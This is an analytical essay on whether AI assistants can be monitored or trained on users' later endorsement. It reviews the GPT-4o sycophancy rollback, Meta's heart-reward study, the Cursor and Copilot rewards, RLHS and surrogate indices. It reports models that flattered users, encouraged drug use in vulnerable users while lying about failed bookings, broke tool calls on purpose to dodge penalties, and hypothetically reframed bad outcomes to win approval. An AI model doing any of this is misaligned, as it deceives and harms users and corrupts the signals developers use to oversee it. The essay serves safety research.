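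A chart is useful only if someone might act on a bad reading. If bad readings rarely change a decision, the chart adds very little optimization pressure. A rule that passes a share p of candidates applies a pressure of log(1/p). A developer that ships every candidate except those with endorsement in the worst 5% applies about 0.05 nats, a fortieth of the pressure of choosing the best of 20. In the example, that rule raises quality and flattery by only 0.08 each on average, compared with 1.32 for choosing the best of 20.

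The candidates the alarm blocks are on average 1.46 units below the mean in both quality and flattery. At c = 0.5, they are clearly bad for users, so the alarm is worth having. At c = 1.5, they are better for users than the average candidate, so the alarm does harm, though only in one launch out of 20. The most likely example of this harm is blocking a model that developers have deliberately made less flattering. Its endorsement may fall even though it has improved, so people should look at conversations before they revert a change because of a low reading.

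The optimizer's curse can also mislead staff when they react to dips. If 2,000 users answer each week and the true share stays at 75% all year, the lowest of the 52 weekly readings will be about 72.8%. The next reading will probably be higher whatever staff change, so they may credit the change and keep it.

Most dashboards lie between these cases, since people who see a number every week tend to care about it. A developer can estimate the optimization pressure by listing the past year's decisions that would have gone differently without the chart and counting the options in each. Three launches with five candidates each, all decided by endorsement, come to about 2.4 nats, slightly more than one choice among 20. If the list includes projects that teams started to raise the number, the count of options will understate the pressure, because those teams were not choosing among candidates that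 varied at random.

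## What happened when assistants were trained and launched on users' ratings?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Four days later, OpenAI started to withdraw it. The company had used users' ratings both as a training reward and in the launch decision, so the episode is relevant to endorsement both as a monitoring metric and as a training reward, although these were immediate ratings, not retrospective endorsement.

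### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI builds each such update from many smaller changes to the training process, which it first tests separately. Training ends with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The candidate changes for April included some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

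OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This could happen even though each change had looked good alone. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering response, and three changes each add 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the response with a net loss of 0.6 points, but all three together give it a net gain of 0.2, so training starts to favor flattery.

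The model generally scored well on OpenAI's offline tests, including those of its behavior, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that this one felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

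*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details about how OpenAI selected the model. Engineers had made many versions and kept the handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests. A version known internally as HH clearly won the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

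OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback. This took about 24 hours and returned users to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged when he complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates.

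### Why the A/B test missed the problem

The reward failed as the claim predicts. The launch decision also failed, which the claim does not predict. It failed because the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward. The test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the model had just been trained on. Its other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage, probably also favor a model that makes people feel good. In MacDermott's terms, OpenAI trained the model on the test and then used the test to validate it.

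Choosing among the finished candidates probably added little to the problem. If the handful was five models, picking the best of them applied only about 0.8 nats of optimization pressure. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reported whether the losing candidates had also trained on the thumbs data. If they had, all of them were probably somewhat sycophantic, and the A/B test included no good model. If they hadn't, users' preference for HH would be evidence that the test favored sycophancy directly. Either way, whether the candidates have trained on a score, or on a closely related one, matters more than whether the developer calls it a launch metric.

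The only check that worked was the testers' impression, which wasn't part of any reward. One success isn't enough to show how reliable that check is, and OpenAI hasn't published a record of the testers' earlier judgments. If they also object to half of the company's good models, their objection to HH was weak evidence.

The episode is weak evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once and has published no experiment that removes the thumbs reward and keeps the rest. It presented its explanation as an early assessment and noted that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. The reward OpenAI added in April also can't explain GG, which was released in March. However, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account, mentions that the company already used thumbs data to shape its models, so an earlier form of the signal may have affected GG.

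It is also unclear whether most users disliked HH. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a minority, and the A/B test may have correctly measured what the average user preferred. OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But it withdrew HH before anyone could learn whether users would have regretted it a month later.

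### Launch rules since April 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early phase in which volunteers try some models and give direct feedback. These rules let people who look at things that user ratings miss veto a launch. An occasional veto applies very little optimization pressure, like the dashboard alarm in the last section.

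Commercial pressure works against such rules. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the dashboard problem described earlier, in which a less flattering model looks worse.

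A developer can also measure an increase in sycophancy and launch anyway. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The earlier model, Grok 4, went along with the user at a rate of 0.07, compared with 0.19 and 0.23 for the two versions of Grok 4.1, even though xAI had trained them to be less sycophantic. A measure of dishonesty also rose, from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 and 0.46 for the new versions. In a comparison on live traffic in the first two weeks of November, users preferred Grok 4.1 to xAI's previous production model 64.78% of the time.

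Grok 4.1 differed from the older model in many other ways, so this doesn't show that users preferred it for its sycophancy. xAI also says it used AI models, not user votes, to score qualities such as style during training. But preference and sycophancy rose together, and anyone who looked only at the preference figure would have seen a clear improvement.

### One signal as monitor and reward

A Meta experiment comes much closer to testing the claim, because it used the same score for monitoring and then for training at different strengths. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can give to responses, which only about one response in a thousand receives. They trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a response was to get one.

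The researchers first used the predictor only for monitoring. They took ten models that hadn't been directly trained on hearts and scored their responses to 10,000 fixed prompts. Each model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts when Meta had tested that model on users. This supports the first half of the claim, but only for hearts. The researchers warned that developers should not approve launches based on the predictor alone, because it mostly responds to a positive tone.

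They then used the heart predictor as a reward in training three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The copies differed only in the weight given to the predictor, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Training used repeated best-of-4 with a KL penalty for roughly 10,000 steps. Each model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the heart predictor | Change in real hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
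|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The predictor was still right about hearts after training, since real users gave the most hearts to the model with the highest predicted score. The predicted score therefore didn't rise because of reward model errors while users' actual responses got worse. Instead, the relationship between hearts and helpfulness changed. Han and colleagues had found that the two usually went together, but the model with the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score. If real hearts had been the gold score in an experiment, all of this training would have counted as progress.

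The evidence for a drop in helpfulness is weaker than it looks. The helpfulness score came from another reward model also used in training, so it wasn't a held-out measure. Han and colleagues also think that the more a model optimizes for hearts, the less room it has to improve at anything else. If so, the third model gained less helpfulness than the first but didn't necessarily lose any. The 9.7% figure also has a wide confidence interval, from about 1% to 19%.

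The third model started to say goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model learned this pattern, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without hearts.

The goodbyes probably explain very little of the gain in hearts. They became more common by about 2 percentage points, and if each was twice as likely as an average response to get a heart, they raised total hearts by only about 2%, compared with an overall rise of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which the researchers found with a sentiment classifier and by reading responses. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Penalizing needless goodbyes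 would therefore fix the obvious fault but leave nearly all of the change in tone, and the developer still wouldn't know whether that change was good for users.

Han and colleagues found that they could predict several other quick signals as well as hearts, but that very long-term ones, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model. Endorsement after a month is a long-term signal, so its predictor would probably start out worse than the one for hearts.

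### When only a few users can be gamed

An average over users can hide harm to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether an assistant would learn through training to find such users. They mostly trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and other language models played the users and rated the responses. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant toward the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then used the updated assistant in the next round. Their training method, KTO, needs only single responses labeled good or bad.

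In one of the four settings, users wanted support for a harmful choice, such as returning to drugs. In another, they asked the assistant to book something and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The other two involved users who were undecided about a risky action and users with strong political views. When all users were gameable, meaning that harmful responses could win their approval, the assistant began to behave harmfully within a few rounds, for example by encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had been made.

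The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the drug-use setting gameable and gave the assistant notes on each user's character. After training, it encouraged harmful choices when the notes described someone as gullible and gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else. Training favored this behavior because it earns the highest possible rating from both groups.

An endorsement dashboard would be very unlikely to reveal this. Suppose half of the gameable users would have been glad to have an honest assistant, and all of them are glad to have the manipulative one. With 2% of users affected, the overall share of glad users rises by one percentage point, about as much as the result of a 2,000-person survey varies by chance. Real affected groups can be even smaller. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania,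 which would be one or two people in such a survey.

Standard tests also did not detect this behavior. On a public test of sycophantic answers, where higher scores are worse, the assistant scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% gameable users. Two common remedies had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, the sycophancy score fell to 0.06, but the assistant remained about as harmful toward gameable users. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the assistant in the booking setting stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. This is harder to detect because a single doubtful remark, such as one about a film festival, looks like ordinary advice.

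No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful responses. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that even a tiny minority is enough. They also cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real evaluators, though the bugs that Chandna and colleagues found weaken that evidence. The notes also made gameable users unusually easy to identify. In follow-up experiments where half of the users were gameable, the assistant could still often identify them from subtler clues, though in some of those experiments it was a little less accurate.

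The result applies more to users' ratings than to paid raters'. An assistant usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, but it may have a lot of information about a user, particularly if it has a memory of earlier conversations.

### Goblins

Training can also spread a habit far beyond the situations in which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check of verbal tics, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

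OpenAI didn't find the cause until after GPT-5.4, when the creatures became even more common. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response was nearly 80 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response. OpenAI had trained its models for this personality with a dedicated reward, so staff compared training responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward gave higher scores to the responses with creatures.

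The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused responses from reinforcement learning as examples in later supervised training. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and dropped the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

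This episode isn't a direct test of training on endorsement, because the reward scored style and did not come from users. It does show how such a problem can go unnoticed. No test score fell and no training metric jumped. OpenAI found the problem by counting words in real conversations, a measure that had not been used as a reward, and people thought to count goblins only because they had seen some. Flattery is harder to catch this way because it has no telltale word. The spread is also a warning to a developer that plans to train on endorsement for one kind of task, such as coding, and expects its assistant's personal advice to stay the same.

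### Coding assistants that train on live use

Coding tools provide the best evidence that training on live signals can help users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

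0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

A model trained only on the acceptance rate could raise it by staying silent unless it was almost certain that its suggestion would be accepted, much as the assistant in the first section raises endorsement by refusing difficult requests. Cursor's reward discourages this because silence scores zero, so the model gives up reward whenever it withholds a suggestion that would probably have been useful. A developer could reward endorsement the same way, with a positive reward when the user is glad, a negative one when the user has regrets, and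 zero for a refusal.

The choice of signal can cause problems even in a simple task like code completion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub then also measured how many of the accepted characters programmers kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning erred in the other direction by padding its code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

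Cursor later applied live training to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two ways in which Composer exploited its reward. At first Cursor discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the second when monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and then changed the reward.

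In an A/B test, 2.28% more of an improved Composer's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, and both measures are probably close to the signals the model trained on, as the thumbs data were in the GPT-4o case. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because people who need working code will notice it, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want.

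That condition is much easier to meet for code than for advice. A programmer usually finds out quickly whether an edit works, and Composer gets feedback within about an hour. Someone who has received flattering advice about a quarrel may never find out that it was bad, and so has nothing to report. Frequent releases are another obstacle. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, which would mean 144 versions in the 30 days before the first users could say whether they were glad they had relied on the original.

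## Does asking users later remove the problem or move it?

Asking users later is worthwhile only if they judge an assistant differently once they have acted on its advice. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how AI use can weaken people's control over their own decisions, has the best evidence from real use. It used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the "disempowerment potential" of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each type occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

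The researchers analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was substantially below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted Claude's value judgment or acted on its advice. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to write "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me".

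People therefore seem to like a ready-made message when they get it but less once they have sent it, which is the reason to ask later. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the researchers point out, the signs that someone had acted often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were partly built into the category. The result shows that people who regret following advice also rate the conversation badly, but not how many of those who followed such advice came to regret it. A survey could find out by asking what happened next, which conversations seldom reveal. About 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, but only about 0.6% contained signs of actual disempowerment.

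Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, as their ratings stayed above average even when they appeared to have acted on those beliefs. In a group of about 50 such cases, people had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance with Claude's encouragement. Some ended relationships or lost money, and most went on believing. A month later, they would probably have told a developer they were glad of Claude's help. Asking later helps only if users can recognize a bad result, and a false belief can prevent that.

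### Training on simulated hindsight

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether later judgments can serve as a reward. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the assistant's words can make the prediction too optimistic. Training on such ratings would favor an assistant that raises people's hopes.

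In their main experiment, an assistant advised a shopper choosing among three versions of a product, such as a television. The assistant could see the eight features of each version, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The shopper's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought didn't meet the requirement. If it did, utility was the lowest price of any suitable version divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,800 when a suitable television cost $1,500 would score 0.83.

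A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the shopper and judged which of two assistants had given better service. In one condition it judged right after the conversation and the purchase decision. In the other it first learned whether the product met the requirement. This information was generated independently of what the assistant had written, so a false claim about 8K resolution could not change what the shopper learned. The researchers then trained Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the judgments.

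When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO on immediate judgments, its average rating ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shoppers' true utility fell to −0.71. The model had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. When it was trained on hindsight judgments, its average rating was only 0.41, but true utility rose during training and ended at 0.18. In this condition, the reward was only the shopper's judgment, so utility served as a held-out measure. This result is the main evidence against the view that later endorsement must fail once a developer trains on it.

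With immediate judgments, PPO left shoppers worse off than DPO did (−0.71 against −0.51). With hindsight judgments, both methods reached 0.18. The two methods differ in more than how hard they optimize, but these results are what one would expect if harder optimization does damage mainly when the training signal is bad.

Liang and colleagues then tested two 8-billion-parameter assistants on 200 people, who each completed one shopping scenario. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

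| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate judgments | Assistant trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer that looked only at the first rating would have seen a tie. The assistants' second ratings differed by more than a point and ranked them in the same order as the utility score.

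Shopping for a television with a fixed requirement is close to the best case for hindsight ratings. The outcome was a single fact that every participant would interpret the same way, the median participant spent about five minutes on the whole study, and the assistant had no contact with the shopper between the purchase and the second rating. But someone who has followed advice about a quarrel with their sister has to interpret an ambiguous outcome, perhaps while still discussing it with the assistant.

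Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback approaches the ideal as evaluators see more of what follows. In their model, the outcome at each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. After N steps, the unseen future accounts for at most γᴺ⁺¹ of everything that could matter. If steps are weeks and γ is 0.9, a survey after four weeks misses up to 59% of the total, and one after a year misses less than 1%. A month is long enough to discover that a television lacks 8K, but may be too short to notice a gradual loss of skill. The proof also assumes that evaluators correctly weigh whatever they have seen, apart from random error, but the users who kept their false beliefs did not.

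### A prediction in place of the answer

RLHS avoids the wait by having a model supply the outcome within seconds. Real users' answers come too late for a training run, so the developer has to train the assistant to score well on a prediction of those answers.

Economists have a standard way to make such predictions. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define the index as the expected long-term outcome given what one can observe early:

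index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Here Y is the long-term outcome, S is the early signals and X is what was known about a person beforehand. To estimate how a new version of an assistant affects endorsement, a developer would need two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version and records early signals, such as clicks and whether they finished their task. The second comes from earlier users and includes both their early signals and their answers to the one-month survey. The developer uses the second set to learn how the signals predict the answers, then uses this relationship to predict answers for everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect on later endorsement is the difference between the average predictions for the two versions.

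The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that the two groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment guarantees. The second, called surrogacy, is that the new version affects the later outcome only through the early signals. If two users both finished their tasks and clicked thumbs-up, knowing which version each used must not help predict whether they will be glad in a month. The third is that early signals predict later outcomes in the same way in both sets of data.

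All three can hold well enough in practice. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program in California by setting aside the long-term results from one of its four sites. The first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and public aid were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the nine-year results. But the researchers could run this test only because they had the long-term results. A developer scoring a new model can't check surrogacy, because its long-term answers come only from people who didn't use that model.

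Online platforms have long relied on early signals to make launch decisions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, suggests that chatbot developers may face a similar problem in judging long-term effects. Participants largely agreed that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It concludes that the extra tests a company can run by deciding early are probably worth more than the added reliability of waiting.

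Early effects reverse more often in some cases, including when a platform changes how it treats low-quality content. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed some of the rules that pushed down clickbait and similar content. After a month, most measures of the group's activity were higher, with about 0.4% more items viewed, but after two years its activity was lower. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in a comparison group. These exceptions are closer to flattery, because a user who clicks on clickbait resembles one who approves of flattering advice, and in both cases the early signal is misleading.

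Average use can also rise while more users leave, which researchers call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that strongly raises engagement among loyal users and slightly lowers it among those likely to cancel. Suppose 900 loyal users each spend an extra hour a week with an assistant, while 100 less committed users each spend half an hour less and 20 of them leave. Average use rises by 51 minutes a week, but the assistant loses 2% of its users.

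These problems arise even when nobody is trying to raise the early signal. One workshop participant gave an example of a team that does try. In past experiments, seven-day engagement may have predicted 60-day engagement. The team can raise the seven-day figure by sending every user a notification every seven days, but the figure then no longer predicts what it used to. Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming". It violates surrogacy in the way that training would, since training also rewards changes that raise the prediction by breaking its link to the later answer.

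One round of optimization doesn't have to break the link between early signals and long-term outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose which customers a company should target to raise its revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing customers directly by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. A good index can therefore be a better target than the early signals it uses. But the company had a limited set of options and no way to make a customer look more promising than they were, whereas training can change the behavior that the prediction relies on.

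### How a prediction can undo the benefit of waiting

Suppose users' immediate ratings of a response reflect q + f, where q is its quality and f its flattery, while their answers a month later reflect q + 0.3f because most of the flattery's effect has worn off. If the developer could train directly on the later answers, a unit of flattery would earn 30% as much reward as a unit of quality.

Now suppose the developer has to predict the later answers from immediate ratings. If quality and flattery varied independently and equally in past conversations, a rating one point higher reflected, on average, half a point more quality and half a point more flattery. Later endorsement was therefore higher by 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 points, so the best prediction is 0.65(q + f). Training on this prediction rewards flattery exactly as much as quality, just as training on the immediate ratings would.

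A second early signal helps. Suppose the developer also knows whether users redid the work themselves, a signal that reflects quality and random noise in equal amounts. The best prediction then has a weight of 0.77 on quality and 0.53 on flattery.

| What the assistant trains on | Weight on quality | Weight on flattery | Reward for flattery relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 1 | 1 | 100% |
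| Prediction from the immediate rating | 0.65 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Prediction from the rating and redone work | 0.77 | 0.53 | 70% |
| Actual answers a month later | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |

A developer making a launch decision can wait for the answers in the last row, but in training it has to accept one of the predictions. A reward model that reads the whole conversation may distinguish flattery from quality better than these two signals do, which would bring the reward for flattery closer to 30%. But the assistant may learn to affect the new signals too. For example, it could give users work that is too complicated to check, which would make them less likely to redo it.

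Simulated hindsight is also a prediction, but its weakness is that training can reward the simulator's mistakes. In RLHS, the simulator never sees the conversation, so the assistant can't talk it into a better outcome. Liang and colleagues rightly conclude that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, but the assistant does influence what the user decides to do. If the simulator overestimates how often a blunt message repairs a friendship, training on its outcomes will favor advice to send blunt messages. In the shopping experiment, using the assistant's own, weaker model as the simulator lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12 under PPO, but a model can simulate whether a television has 8K resolution far more reliably than how a sister will react to a message.

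### A second way to earn a good answer

Training an assistant on even a perfect prediction of users' later answers would reward whatever sways those answers. The effect of flattery fades, but other influences may depend on the assistant still being around when the user forms a judgment. For instance, after a badly handled conversation with the user's sister, the assistant could say that her anger proves the advice was right. It could also take credit for things that went well, or suggest that any other approach would have ended worse. The variable l (for "lever") is the amount of such behavior.

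Suppose the assistant trains on the reward q + 0.3f + 0.5l, and that producing any of the three costs effort equal to half the sum of their squares. Training then maximizes

q + 0.3f + 0.5l − (q² + f² + l²)/2.

Each quantity rises until the cost of one more unit equals its weight in the reward, so training ends at q = 1, f = 0.3 and l = 0.5. Under immediate ratings, the reward is q + f, because an assistant can't influence a later judgment that no one asks for. Training then ends at q = 1, f = 1 and l = 0. Waiting cuts flattery from 1 to 0.3 but introduces a second distortion by raising the lever from 0 to 0.5.

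Whether users gain from the exchange depends on how harmful each kind of behavior is. In the table, one unit of flattery cancels the benefit of one unit of quality.

| Reward | Quality | Flattery | Lever | True benefit if the lever is as harmful as flattery | True benefit if the lever is twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later judgment | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

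In this example, waiting helps as long as a unit of the lever does less than 1.4 times the harm of a unit of flattery. Flattery may leave someone with too high an opinion of a business plan. Using the lever to persuade them that a bad outcome was a good one also stops them from learning from it, so it would plausibly do more harm per unit. The numbers are invented, so the example can't settle whether waiting is worthwhile, but it shows that a drop in flattery isn't enough to prove that it is.

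Selection and training differ most in how much they increase a model's influence on users' later judgments. Suppose a developer doesn't train on the later answers but uses them to pick the best of 20 candidate models. Quality and flattery vary among the candidates with a standard deviation of 1. Influence on later judgments has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because nobody has trained the candidates to have it. The winner then gains about 1.79 units of quality, 0.54 units of flattery and less than 0.01 units of influence. The gain in flattery is 30% of the gain in quality under both selection and training. Relative to quality, however, influence increases a hundred times as much under training, because training can build up behavior that is almost absent at the start, while selection can only pick up behavior that some candidate already shows.

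This argument supports the claim better than the difference in optimization pressure alone does. But the GPT-4o case suggests that it holds only if nothing else in training has taught the candidates the same behavior. An assistant trained on return visits or thumbs-up clicks might learn to reassure people about past decisions, since reassured users also come back and click thumbs-up.

A longer delay doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Users see more of the outcome, which should reduce the weight on flattery, but the assistant also gets more chances to shape how they see it. Someone who uses an assistant once a week will talk to it about four times before a one-month survey and about 50 times before a one-year survey. If the user asked about buying a television, the facts would probably outweigh the assistant's influence. If the user asked about a conflict and the assistant is their main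 confidant, the weight on l could grow with time.

The users with false beliefs show that an assistant could influence later judgments, since Claude's confirmation apparently helped keep theirs favorable. This doesn't show that training on later endorsement would produce more such confirmation. Anthropic's researchers didn't study a model trained on later judgments, and nobody has published an experiment that trained an assistant on real people's answers from weeks after the event. RLHS shows that training on later judgments can work when l is impossible by design, but the case where l is possible remains untested.

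### The dispute over long-term satisfaction

To remedy the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it collects and uses feedback. Joe Edelman, who researches how AI systems could represent people's values, objected that long-term satisfaction correlates with addiction.

OpenAI's plan and Edelman's objection address different distortions. The plan should reduce the first, because praise that pleases someone today will often have lost its appeal in a month. Facebook and YouTube had a similar experience, when their long-run figures revealed harm from clickbait that short-run figures had missed. But those figures measured activity, which an addictive product can also keep high for years, so they don't answer Edelman's objection, which concerns the second distortion. Dependence is a way to influence users' later judgment, perhaps the most effective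 one, because the more someone needs an assistant, the harder it is for them to conclude that they would be better off without it.

Some users already depend heavily on AI. Anthropic found signs of severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and of severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200. Some users consulted Claude before almost every decision or became distressed about message limits, and others said that no one else understood them. Many of these users would presumably say they were satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* compares the risk to that of social media, which people can get used to so gradually that they notice its downsides only after they depend on it.

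A measure can be useful even if it correlates with addiction. Heavy users of a good tool are also satisfied in the long run, and some would struggle to give it up. The measure's usefulness depends on whether an assistant can raise satisfaction more easily by making people dependent than by helping them. Nobody has measured this. Helping is probably easier for a coding assistant, because the user can see whether the program runs, but it may not be for an assistant that offers companionship.

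The wording of the question also matters. A dependent user is likely to say yes to "Are you satisfied with the assistant?" But "Are you glad you relied on it this much?" is about the dependence itself, and someone who can't stop using a product may still wish they used it less. Edelman's objection therefore applies less to endorsement than to satisfaction, although endorsement fails in the same way if the assistant has also changed how much reliance the person considers too much.

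A later survey will make the assistant look too good if unhappy users have left, as will a survey sent only to users who finished their task. Sigerson and colleagues list a related bias as an open problem, which is that experiments tend to overrepresent the most active users. A developer can avoid this by choosing whom to survey at the time of use and contacting them later, even if they have left.

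OpenAI's announcement doesn't define long-term satisfaction or explain how the company would measure it. If the company asks people directly, it can compare candidate models before a launch, but it has to wait for the answers. If it wants to use the signal in training, it will need a measure that is available sooner. Return visits are the most convenient option, but people can also return out of habit.

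## Can a developer act on endorsement and still keep a trustworthy measure of it?

An endorsement survey helps users only if someone acts on the answers, but acting on them creates pressure that can distort them. A developer can't avoid this entirely, but it can choose how strongly to optimize the assistant for the survey, and it can use one measure to guide changes to the assistant and another to check the result.

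### A pass mark instead of a maximum

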